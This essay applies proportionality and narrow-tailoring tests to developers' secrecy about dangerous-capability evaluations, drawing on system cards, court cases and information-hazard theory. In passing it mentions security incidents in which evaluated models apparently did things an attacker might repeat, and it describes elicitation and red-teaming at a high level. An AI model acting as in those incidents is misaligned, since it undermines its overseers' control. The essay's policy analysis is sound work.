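# Applying proportionality tests to secrecy about dangerous AI capabilities

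## What is kept secret about dangerous AI capabilities, and on what grounds?

AI developers test their most capable models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. Outside evaluators and government bodies also run such tests. Some of the results are published, and the rest are withheld, usually on the grounds that publishing them would help people do harm. That is sometimes plainly true, but the same reason could be given for hiding an embarrassing score or a failed safeguard, and outside readers cannot easily tell the difference.

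Courts face a similar problem when a government limits a right for security reasons. Many apply a proportionality test, and US courts sometimes ask whether the limit is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts no more than is necessary for its purpose. To apply tests like these to AI secrecy, we first need to know what there is to hide and what reasons people give for hiding it.

### From threat model to decision

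A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully. The paper's list of dangerous capabilities includes cyberattack, weapons acquisition, manipulation and building other AI systems. It argues that the results should inform decisions about whether to train or release a model and how tightly to guard it.

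Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, shows how this works in practice. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) The process starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. One of Anthropic's threat models concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches the matching threshold, CB-1, when it could significantly help such people. It reaches a higher threshold, CB-2, when it could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon.

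Evaluators then test what the model can do at its best, using prompting, software tools and sometimes extra training to bring out its full ability, a process called elicitation. For several tests Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer looks weaker than it is. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. On a multiple-choice virology test it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Another test asked for DNA designs that would get past gene-synthesis companies' screening of orders. The model met all five grading criteria for one pathogen out of ten, and Anthropic's lower level of concern begins when a model meets them for all ten.

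Human experts also rated the model's uplift, meaning how much it increases someone's chance of causing harm compared with not having it. The biologists' median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 corresponds to a world-leading expert. One chemist gave it 0, and nobody gave it 4.

Anthropic used a good deal of judgment, not a formula, to get from these scores to a release decision. The company found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model crosses CB-1, and treated the model as though it did. It judged that the model falls short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas and errors that only an expert would catch, but still restricted some advanced biology. Someone who sees only the scores cannot check these judgments.

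### Who holds the results

The developer knows the most about a model because its staff know how they built it and can examine it in ways that outsiders usually cannot. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators can often put questions to a model but not inspect its internal workings, and that they receive limited technical information and only days to do their work. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

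Some evaluators can read material that is withheld from the public. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of the report with five passages that the public text lacks, and on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on non-public evidence. This is useful because it alerts readers to the hidden evidence, but they still can't judge whether that evidence is good.

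Governments get results when their own institutes run tests or when developers share findings. Unlike developers, they also have the rules they use to choose models for review and decide what happens afterward.

### What there is to withhold

"Secrecy about dangerous capabilities" can refer to at least nine different things. The table lists them alongside the descriptions in Anthropic's September card of the tests on known biological weapons and of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

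| Item | What it is | What the card gives |
|---|---|---|
| The fact of a test | That someone tested this model for this ability | The tests and the partners who helped build them |
| The threshold | The level of ability that triggers a decision | Definitions in words, with numbers for the automated tests |
| The score | How the model did | Scores, and ratings from individual experts |
| The method | How testers ran and graded the test | An outline; the five DNA criteria appear by number and broad purpose, with earlier cards cited for detail |
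| The elicitation technique | The prompts, tools and extra training behind the result | General terms, such as web search and research tools |
| The questions and answers | The content of the test itself | None; the ten pathogens go unnamed |
| The transcripts | The record of what testers and model wrote | None; a paraphrase of the experts' impressions |
| The outputs | The plans or designs that the model produced | Ratings of their feasibility |
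| The government's review rules | The criteria and procedure by which officials judge a model | Nothing; these are not Anthropic's to publish |

The pattern seems fairly sensible. Anthropic named the crop disease in a defensive exercise, where teams of biologists planned how to make plants resist it, so it appears to have withheld the names of the other pathogens because of the hazard rather than out of habit.

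Closely related pieces of information can deserve opposite treatment, because a warning about a dangerous capability is useful to defenders even if the methods for eliciting it stay secret. In *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) observe that a company or country may want to tell others when a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, so that they can act on it. They add that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system could be too sensitive to share.

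Some secrecy goes further than the table suggests. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the February document that METR reviewed, lists an appendix whose title is blacked out. Anthropic redacted an entire incident from the August edition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company had given its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to check the draft for omissions and excessive redaction. Mythos 5 wrote that the incident was among the most informative about alignment, argued that Anthropic could have printed an abstracted version, and added that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic published the criticism and left the redaction in place. A model is hardly a neutral reviewer of its own developer, but it made a specific complaint that Anthropic hid the whole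 event when hiding the details might have been enough.

Transcripts are harder to argue about because they mix dangerous material with material that is merely embarrassing. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents from a review of 141,006 evaluation runs, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent a follow-up letter listing questions that the company had not fully answered, including what task prompts the models had received and what their reasoning traces (the models' written working) contained. Such a record might show an attacker how to repeat what the models did, but it might equally show that the company set the task up carelessly, and nobody can tell which without reading it.

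### The grounds for secrecy

Developers most readily cite misuse as the ground for secrecy, and it takes two forms. An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A clear example would be a working fix for a failed step in making a weapon. An attention hazard is the risk that publicity draws people to a harmful possibility they would otherwise have ignored. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives both as reasons for caution in its *Issue Brief* on biological evaluations.

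Attention hazard is the broader of the two, because information can pose it without containing any instructions. A score can be enough, or even the fact that someone ran a test. Shevlane and colleagues recall a remark that no secret of the 1940s was worth more than the fact that a nuclear bomb could be built, and they warn that evaluation results could likewise spur investment in new weapons programmes. Developers do not apply this reasoning everywhere, which would leave almost nothing publishable. In August 2026, before releasing its model Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the highest level of hacking ability on its own scale, and gave transparency with the public and with security specialists as its reason. One company's choice does not prove such announcements harmless, but it weakens the case for treating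 every headline finding as too dangerous to publish.

Redactions can protect commercial interests as well as the public. In a February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explained that it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would expose commercially sensitive material without a "commensurate public benefit". Anthropic (2025) had used nearly the same criteria in a pilot report the previous October. Under this wording, public benefit is weighed only when the text is commercially sensitive. Text that would increase the risk of misuse can be removed however small the increase and whatever the benefit of publishing it.

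Each of the remaining grounds protects somebody different, and so has to be argued separately.

**Security of the developer's systems.** Descriptions of filters, monitoring and access controls can help someone break into a system or get round its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who learns where a safety filter is weak, which could help adversaries if it leaked. To justify withholding a passage, the developer needs to show that it would help someone attack the current system. Once engineers have fixed the flaw, the argument loses most of its force, unless other systems share it.

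When a trade secret is disclosed, the company loses and its rivals gain. Companies have a real interest in preventing this because, according to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator can sometimes work out a model's size and architecture just from the probabilities it assigns to words. But a claim that publication would help terrorists does not support protecting trade secrets, and fear of competitors is a poor reason to withhold information from a regulator bound to confidentiality.

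**Leakage into training data.** Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published test can end up in the training data of the next model, which then does well because it has seen the answers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends holding back part of every test set for this reason. It adds that the withheld part must be large to help much, because a developer could use the released questions to generate similar ones for training. This reason for secrecy would apply equally to a harmless arithmetic test. It is a reason to withhold questions and answers, but not scores, and chiefly from developers.

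**Pressure on competitors.** Shevlane and colleagues worry that sharing results before release could tip off rival firms, who might then rush out their own models and spend less time on safety. They suggest that developers tell one another only when a model passes some high threshold, and withhold the details until deployment, when this reason for secrecy no longer applies.

One ground for secrecy is that staff and officials may argue more frankly if their drafts and disagreements stay private. This is a reason to keep deliberations confidential, but not obviously a reason to withhold the resulting rule or finding. The distinction matters for the unpublished White House framework for testing AI models. Even deliberations can be disclosed in outline. As The Next Web noted, the review of Anthropic's August report disclosed that senior people had disagreed over whether to raise the company's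 estimate of risk. The review did not print their exchanges.

A developer may redact a single passage on several of these grounds at once. Unless the developer says which ones, outsiders can't tell what would have to change before the passage could be published.

### Secrecy is not the same as restricted access

A developer can restrict who uses a capability without hiding that it exists. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with filters on high-risk biology and hacking requests, and lets only vetted individuals and organisations use Mythos directly, with looser filters. It still published the test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also states that the model meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and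 devise ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had nonetheless planned to limit the most advanced security work to a group of testers at first. When such restrictions work, they weaken the case for hiding the finding that a model has a dangerous capability, because readers who learn about the capability still cannot use it. They weaken the case less for hiding a test answer or a finished design, because anyone with a copy can use it.

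A developer can also keep the restriction secret. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said in the system card that in a narrow set of cases it would alter requests for help with building advanced AI models without telling the user. After an angry reaction, it reversed course within 48 hours, according to the LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The restriction remained, but users now see when the system switches them to a weaker model.

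Restrictions can leave the public knowing less even when nobody intends secrecy. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. On one benchmark, every prompt went to the weaker model. The remedy is to give evaluators access, which need not mean publication. Charnock and colleagues point to non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, all of which other industries use.

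A developer or government that cites danger as a reason for secrecy therefore has to settle which of these items the stated danger justifies hiding, from whom, and for how long.

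## What do proportionality and narrow tailoring require?

Judges in Canada, the UK and many other countries apply the proportionality test as a fixed series of questions: what the limit on a right is for, whether it works, whether something milder would have worked as well, and whether the gain is worth the loss. Narrow tailoring is part of a related US test. Lawyers developed both tests for disputes between a state and somebody whose right it had limited, so they need some adjustment before anyone can apply them to a company that keeps an evaluation result secret.

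### The four steps

The best-known statement of the proportionality test comes from a minor drug case, the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Police had found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and $619.45. He told them that the oil was for his own use and the money came from a workers' compensation cheque. The law at the time required a person caught with a drug to prove that he did not intend to traffic in it, or be found guilty of an offence that carried up to life in prison. This limited Oakes's right to be presumed innocent. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms permits reasonable limits on rights if the government can justify them "in a free and democratic society", and the judges had to decide what such a justification requires.

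The judges began with the aim, which must be important enough to override a right and must at least concern something "pressing and substantial". Reducing drug trafficking easily qualified. They then considered the means, which must be suitable, meaning that they advance the aim. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to this part of the Charter, describes this requirement as a causal link. The law used against Oakes failed this test because somebody who has a small amount of a drug may well intend to use it himself, so possession alone is poor evidence of trafficking.

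That was enough to decide the case. If the law had been suitable, the court would have considered necessity (whether the law impaired the right as little as possible) and then balancing. In balancing, the more harm a limit does, the more important its aim must be.

The government has to prove all of this. The court reasoned that limits on rights are exceptions, so whoever defends a limit must justify it. The standard of proof is the ordinary civil one, more likely than not, but judges must apply it rigorously. The court thought proof beyond reasonable doubt was too demanding for concepts as imprecise as "reasonableness".

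The UK Supreme Court set out the same test as four questions in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). Later British courts usually cite Lord Reed's version, which the majority endorsed even though he dissented on the result. His wording is more exact than the Canadian court's on necessity and balancing. On necessity, a milder measure counts against the government only if it would not unacceptably compromise the aim, so the government need not accept an alternative that protects people much less. On balancing, judges weigh the measure's harm against the importance of the aim, but they count that importance only to the extent that the measure will contribute to the aim.

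That last qualification matters for secrecy about AI. Preventing a biological attack is about as important an aim as a government can have, and if the test counted the aim's full importance, almost any redaction would pass. Lord Reed's version counts only the difference that the particular redaction makes to the chance of an attack, which may be large, tiny or zero.

### A worked example: the Treasury and the Iranian bank

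*Bank Mellat* shows how the steps work. In October 2009 the Treasury ordered UK financial firms to stop all business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme.

The aim was to hinder the development of nuclear weapons, which is plainly important enough. It was harder to show that the measure suited that aim. Shutting a bank out of London's financial markets might well obstruct a weapons programme that needs to pay its suppliers, but the UK Supreme Court majority thought the risk came with banking in general, and that Bank Mellat posed no more of it than comparable banks the Treasury had left alone. They called the choice of one bank arbitrary and irrational.

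On necessity, the same Act of Parliament offered obvious alternatives. The Treasury could have ordered closer checks on a customer, extra monitoring or regular reports, all of which would have let the bank go on trading. To pass this step, the Treasury would have to explain why those powers fell too far short. Balancing then takes into account the harm the ban did. The bank put its lost revenue at about $25 million a year, could not draw on 183 million euros deposited with its London subsidiary, and lost important banking relationships to competitors. The majority found the order disproportionate to any contribution it could rationally be expected to make.

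The court split five to four, largely over how far to trust the government's judgment. The minority, including Lord Reed, thought that the Treasury deserved wide latitude in such matters and had good reasons for not targeting every Iranian bank. The four steps showed where the judges disagreed but did not specify how much they should defer to the government.

Two of the majority's complaints apply readily to AI secrecy. The first is inconsistency. A developer that withholds a type of result its competitors publish should be able to explain why its case is different. The second is that the government defended the order in court with a justification that ministers had not put to Parliament. A reason for secrecy given only after someone objects deserves less trust than one given when the decision was made.

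### Strict scrutiny and narrow tailoring

US courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and to some other limits on rights. The government must show that it has a compelling interest, which is a stricter requirement than a legitimate aim, and that the law is narrowly tailored to that interest. If the law restricts speech because of its content, the government must use the least restrictive means that would serve the interest.

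Judges check whether a law restricts too much or too little. A law is overinclusive if it restricts harmless speech, as a secrecy rule would if it withheld a whole report to keep one paragraph secret. It is underinclusive if it leaves equally harmful speech unrestricted. In American terms, the order against Bank Mellat was underinclusive. Underinclusiveness leaves more people free, but it makes judges suspect that the stated aim is not the real one.

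Strict scrutiny covers much of the same ground as the first three steps of proportionality, but it has no separate balancing step. Suppose a water company's annual safety report contains a table that would help a saboteur very slightly, and the company cannot remove that help without removing the whole table. The table is also the only way residents can learn that there is lead in their water. A law requiring the company to remove the table seems to pass strict scrutiny, because preventing sabotage is a compelling interest and no smaller cut would remove the help. A court using proportionality would still have to weigh the very slight reduction in the risk of sabotage against what the residents lose, and the law would probably fail.

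An American judge might reach the same result by doubting that so small a gain serves a compelling interest. This is effectively balancing, and critics of the US approach complain that it hides the comparison instead of explaining it. Defenders reply that open balancing endangers free speech, because a frightened judge can always find that security weighs more. This objection has some merit, but the balancing step seems hard to avoid for AI secrecy. Many disputed redactions are already small, and the question is whether the little information removed was worth more to the public than the small risk it carried.

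### Stopping publication in advance

US law is even stricter about prior restraint, which means stopping a publication before it appears. In June 1971 the government asked the courts to prevent the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US policy on Vietnam. The US Supreme Court refused by six votes to three in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), four days after the hearing. Its short unsigned opinion held that any prior restraint faces "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and that the government had not overcome that presumption.

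The six justices wrote separately about what would have justified blocking publication. Justice Black thought no court could ever forbid the publication of news. Justice Brennan allowed a very narrow exception for information such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, and he left open whether it might extend in peacetime to information that would set off a nuclear war. Even then, the government would have to prove that publication "must inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause a disaster of that kind. He noted that the government had argued only that publication "could", "might" or "may" do harm.

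Justices Stewart and White accepted much more of the government's case and still voted against it. Stewart thought the government was right about some of the documents, but could not say that releasing any of them would "surely" do direct, immediate and irreparable damage. White was confident that publication would do substantial damage. He also raised what amounts to an objection about suitability, doubting that an order would achieve much because the newspapers had already begun to publish and many unauthorised people had copies.

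Few claims about dangerous AI capabilities would meet a standard like Brennan's, which requires that harm follow "inevitably" and "immediately". An evaluation score can raise the chance of harm only if somebody reads it, decides to act on it and has the means. Even a working weapon design does no harm until somebody builds the weapon, so the harm would hardly be inevitable or immediate, although it is hard to believe that a modern court would allow the design to be published on that ground.

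The ruling protected newspapers that already had the documents, but it did not oblige the government to release anything. Stewart thought that the executive had a duty to guard its own secrets, and White warned that editors might still face prosecution after publishing. The 1971 presumption against prior restraints would probably apply to a government order forbidding an outside evaluator to publish its findings, but it would not apply to a government's decision to keep its own testing rules secret.

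### Versions of the test written for secrecy

Under US law, people who want a government document rely mostly on freedom-of-information statutes. International human rights law treats access to official information as part of freedom of expression. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information as well as to impart it. In *General comment No. 34* (2011), the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interprets Article 19 as including a right of access to information held by public bodies. The US has ratified the Covenant, but its courts do not enforce it directly.

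Article 19(3) allows a state to restrict these freedoms only if the restriction has a basis in law, protects the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals, and is necessary and proportionate. The requirement of a legal basis, which the Canadian Charter also contains, comes before the four steps. For the Committee, the law must be available to the public and precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and it may not give officials unlimited discretion. A state that restricts information under unpublished rules therefore fails this requirement, however dangerous the information is.

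The Committee illustrates necessity with a ban on commercial advertising in one language, meant to protect speakers of another. The ban fails the test if the state could protect them without restricting expression. The Committee also considers it incompatible with the Covenant to withhold information of legitimate public interest that does not harm national security, and generally inappropriate for secrecy laws to cover scientific progress. "Generally" allows exceptions, which would presumably include some findings about biological weapons.

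The state bears the burden of showing "the precise nature of the threat" in the individual case and "a direct and immediate connection" between the expression and that threat. The Committee also does not grant states a margin of appreciation, the latitude that the minority in *Bank Mellat* emphasized heavily.

The fullest version of these requirements for secrecy is the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), better known as the Tshwane Principles. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres wrote them after consulting more than 500 experts from over 70 countries. The principles draw on international and national law but are not law themselves.

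Under Principle 3, a government may withhold information only if disclosure would create a real and identifiable risk of significant harm to a legitimate national security interest. That risk must outweigh the public interest in disclosure, and secrecy must be the least restrictive way of preventing the harm. The law must also provide for independent oversight and full review by the courts. Principle 4 puts the burden of justifying secrecy on the authority that wants it. The authority must give specific, substantive reasons, and neither asserting a risk nor producing a minister's certificate is enough.

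Courts often describe balancing only in general terms, but the drafters listed what should count. The case for disclosure is stronger if it would show the reasons for a government decision or reveal a threat to public health or safety. Embarrassment to officials does not count. Whoever does the balancing must also consider whether someone could reduce the harm from disclosure, if necessary by spending a reasonable amount. For a software flaw, that might mean paying to fix it before publishing the finding, instead of keeping the finding secret permanently.

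Other principles set specific rules for applying the necessity requirement. An authority may withhold specific passages of a document but must release the rest and at least disclose how much it has withheld. When it classifies something, it must describe the harm it expects and how serious and likely that harm is. It must also set a date or event at which the secrecy will end, and nothing may stay classified indefinitely.

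The Tshwane Principles also distinguish between the existence of a danger and the means of producing it. Governments may keep the production and capabilities of weapons systems secret, but a state's possession of weapons of mass destruction should be public, though not necessarily the details of how it makes them. The Principles also set a very strong presumption in favour of releasing anything that would help people understand or reduce an imminent or actual threat to public safety, including one from a private company's actions. An AI model already in wide use that gives real help with weapons could well be such a threat. It is harder to argue that a worrying score from an unreleased prototype shows an imminent or actual threat.

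### Whom the tests bind

The Charter and the US Bill of Rights restrain governments, and the Covenant binds the countries that joined it. So a private developer that withholds its own test results has not censored anybody, and the public has no constitutional right to read its files. If a law forced the company to publish, the company could claim that the law violated its rights under the US doctrine of compelled speech, and the government would have to justify the law.

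Public and private secrecy can overlap. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, the right of access to information may extend to other entities when they carry out public functions, so it might cover a private evaluator that tests models for a government. If officials order a developer to keep a finding quiet, the state has restricted speech even though the company holds the information.

The Open Society Justice Initiative principles also cover businesses in the national security sector, such as suppliers of weapons or intelligence. These businesses may not cite national security to withhold information unless a responsible public authority has authorised or confirmed the claim. The stated reason is that only the government bears ultimate responsibility for national security. Most AI developers are not primarily security contractors, but the reasoning fits them fairly well, because a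 company can know a great deal about its model but very little about who is trying to build a weapon.

When a developer acts on its own, the proportionality test can serve only as a standard for judging whether its secrecy is justified. If the developer fails the test, critics have grounds for complaint, but no court will order it to release anything.

Some would object that even this goes too far, because companies keep most of their affairs private without giving reasons, and courts devised this standard for governments with police and prisons. The objection is good when the company's reason is commercial. It is weaker when the company says it is withholding something to protect the public, because that is a factual claim about a danger to other people, who can reasonably ask for evidence. In such cases the burden of proof should fall on the developer, because it is usually the only party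 that has both the document and the test records behind it. The Canadian court's reason does not apply here, since the developer has limited nobody's constitutional right.

### From the burden of testing to the burden of secrecy

In *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply proportionality to dangerous-capability evaluations, but they ask how much testing a regulator may demand, not how much secrecy is justified. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has obliged providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, and EU law requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate. Many of the researchers work for the European Commission's AI Office or research centre, although they wrote in a personal capacity (Knowledge4Policy, *New paper in Science*, 2026).

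On their account, an evaluation is suitable if it gives the regulator enough information about a specific risk. It is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation would provide about as much information, and balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the information's value. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* (2026) counts computing, development work and disruption to infrastructure or deployment as burdens. It is a summary from an AI security company whose chief executive is one of the co-authors.

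The paper's working example is a set of benchmarks that test whether a model can find vulnerabilities in software. Plotting evaluations by effectiveness and burden shows which ones lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other evaluation is as effective with less burden. If a test with 200 tasks reveals as much as one with 1,000, the longer test is off the frontier and a regulator should not require it. The balancing step is still needed because the burden of a test on the frontier can still outweigh the value of its results.

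Secrecy changes who pays, and it changes what each step has to compare.

| | Requiring an evaluation, following Mougán and colleagues | Withholding a result |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | The developer, in computing, staff time and delay | Researchers, customers and the public, in lost information |
| Suitability | Does the evaluation give useful information about a specific risk? | Does withholding the result make a specific harm less likely? |
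| Necessity | Would a less burdensome evaluation be about as informative? | Would a smaller redaction, a delay or access for vetted readers protect about as well? |
| Balancing | Does the burden clearly outweigh the information gained? | Does the danger avoided outweigh the information lost? |

The idea of a frontier applies well to secrecy about dangerous AI capabilities. A developer could list its options, from full publication to complete silence, and estimate how much danger each one avoids and how much readers lose. It could then rule out any option that protects no better than a more open one, without deciding how much public knowledge is worth.

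In EU law, as Mougán and colleagues explain it, a measure is suitable only if the authority carries it out consistently and systematically. If a developer redacts a detail that it published in last year's report, and anyone can still download that report, the redaction is unsuitable however dangerous the detail is.

The *Science* paper's rule for close calls should not be applied to secrecy. Under that rule, an evaluation fails the balancing step only if its burden *clearly* outweighs its benefit, so the regulator prevails when the two are nearly equal. A developer that applied the same rule to its own redactions would decide close cases in its own favor. The Tshwane Principles instead require the authority to show that the risk of disclosure outweighs the public interest in it, so close cases result in disclosure.

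Mistaken disclosure is also harder to reverse than mistaken caution. A regulator can drop a burdensome test the following year, and a developer can publish late what it first held back, but nobody can recall a weapon design once people have copied it. This is a reason to withhold first and review later when the possible harm is extreme. The argument is weaker for time-sensitive information, since a warning about a model is of little use to a hospital or bank that has already been attacked with it.

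Measurement requires the hardest adjustment. A developer can count the computing and staff time an evaluation takes, but the danger of publishing the result depends on what an unknown person would do with it and what that person could have done without it. Until somebody estimates both, even the suitability of a redaction is a guess.

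## When does publishing capability information help someone cause harm?

Withholding a finding protects people only if publishing it would have put them in more danger. The suitability step requires only this, but it turns a general worry about dangerous information into a claim that can be tested against evidence. For publication to increase the danger, there must be someone who wants to do harm, is likely to come across the information, does not already have it, can use it, and can get past any defences that others build after reading the same publication.

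### From publication to harm

Suppose a developer has found a way to get unusually detailed weapons advice out of its model and wants to leave the technique out of its system card. Leaving it out prevents harm only if someone who reads the card wants such a weapon, and it would be rash to assume that nobody does. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The phrase "could support" doesn't establish whether any of them meant to build one.

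If a technique has been on a public forum for months, redacting it keeps it from very few people. If only an experienced virologist could follow the advice it produces, it is of little use to anyone else. If other developers would read about it and fix the same weakness within a week, publishing it might make the world safer, even though a few attackers would read it too.

The claim of harm fails if any of the four conditions fails, so doubts about several of them add up quickly. If each had an independent 50% chance of holding, all four would hold one time in sixteen. In practice they are not independent, because people skilled enough to use a piece of information are often skilled enough to have worked it out already. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a "Goldilocks zone" of people who could apply a piece of knowledge but could not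 have discovered it. A national weapons laboratory is probably outside the zone because it could make the discovery itself, and a typical teenager is probably outside it because they could not apply the knowledge. A developer that predicts harm should be able to describe someone inside the zone.

Courts do not require certainty at the suitability step. A redaction that slightly lowers the chance of an attack is suitable, though the benefit may be too small to justify the redaction at the balancing step.

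### Data, ideas and attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "information hazard", which covers much more than help for terrorists. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts the risks partly by what kind of information spreads and partly by whom it affects. Five of his types are relevant to dangerous-capability evaluations.

| Type | How the risk arises | Example from an evaluation |
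|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific data give a reader what they need | A finished design that the model produced |
| Idea hazard | A general idea is enough for a reader who can work out the details | The principle behind an elicitation technique |
| Attention hazard | Publicity singles out one promising route among many known ones | A headline about the kind of attack a model is best at |
| Enemy hazard | An adversary learns something that makes it stronger | The weak point of a safety filter |
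| Competitiveness hazard | A rival gains an advantage, perhaps without meaning any harm | The size or architecture of a model |

Bostrom's full list of information hazards includes embarrassment. A developer can therefore truthfully call something an information hazard when the only likely harm is to its own reputation, so the label alone does not show that a redaction protects the public. Bostrom catalogued possible harms and did not try to estimate how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of openness.

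Publishing a method carries a different risk from publishing a score, because a method shows how to make something happen, not just that a model can do it. Bostrom points out that demonstrating that something is possible can itself help, as it did with the atomic bomb, because a capable group then knows that its effort will not be wasted. This knowledge helps less when several developers have already announced that their models are approaching or crossing danger thresholds.

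A published capability score can help an attacker choose which model to use. If that model is closed and well guarded, the attacker still has to get past its safeguards. If anyone can download it, the attacker can act on the score more easily. Publishing a score can therefore be mildly hazardous for a downloadable model even when the same score could be harmless for a well-guarded one.

Methods deserve more caution than results, because a good elicitation technique may work on models that its inventors never tested. Information about what failed falls in between, because it can save a reader months of work without telling them what succeeds.

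Claims of attention hazard are the hardest to test because they can be made about almost any sentence on danger. Even information that is already public can pose this hazard, since, as Bostrom notes, further discussion can make a known idea more prominent. But he also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. The blacked-out appendix title in Anthropic's February risk report might attract more curiosity than a dull title would have. A developer that withholds information on this ground should at least explain why its report would noticeably increase the publicity the subject already gets.

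### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Publication can also prevent harm, and Shevlane and Dafoe compare the two effects. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or by sharing it among themselves, which they call "counterfactual possession." They also ask whether attackers would notice and understand the publication, and how much else attackers would need. They ask the same questions about defenders, along with whether more people will start working on a remedy, whether an effective remedy exists, and how hard it is to spread.

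The answer varies widely between fields. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the maker can write a fix in weeks and send it to everyone. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, building by building. Publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge is worse still, because it does not help anyone build better defenses against nuclear weapons. For research on viruses, much depends on whether a vaccine is feasible.

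Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded in 2020 that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. For example, criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, and people cannot easily stop recognising each other by voice.

That conclusion does not fully apply to evaluation results. Shevlane and Dafoe were mostly discussing research, code and models that somebody could use directly, whereas a score mainly serves as a warning. For example, Anthropic published a result on DNA designs that get past order screening. A gene-synthesis company that reads it has a reason to improve its screening. An attacker learns that the model succeeded with one pathogen, but not which one. The published part therefore helps defenders more than attackers,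 and Anthropic could share the designs privately with the companies that do the screening.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that a finding may as well be published because somebody else will soon publish it. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This seems right for information that nobody has released, since otherwise every developer could use the same excuse and together they would publish everything, but it doesn't justify withholding what is already public. Their framework also considers only the security benefits of publication, so even if publishing a finding would help attackers more than defenders, the case for withholding it would still have to be balanced against the other benefits of publishing.

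### What uplift trials measure

The best evidence on whether people can use dangerous biological information comes from uplift trials. These usually compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet, so they account for what participants could have found without the model. But they measure help from a model, not from a published report about one. Reading a system card helps far less than being able to question the model for weeks.

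*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. About half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

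So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide range (0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

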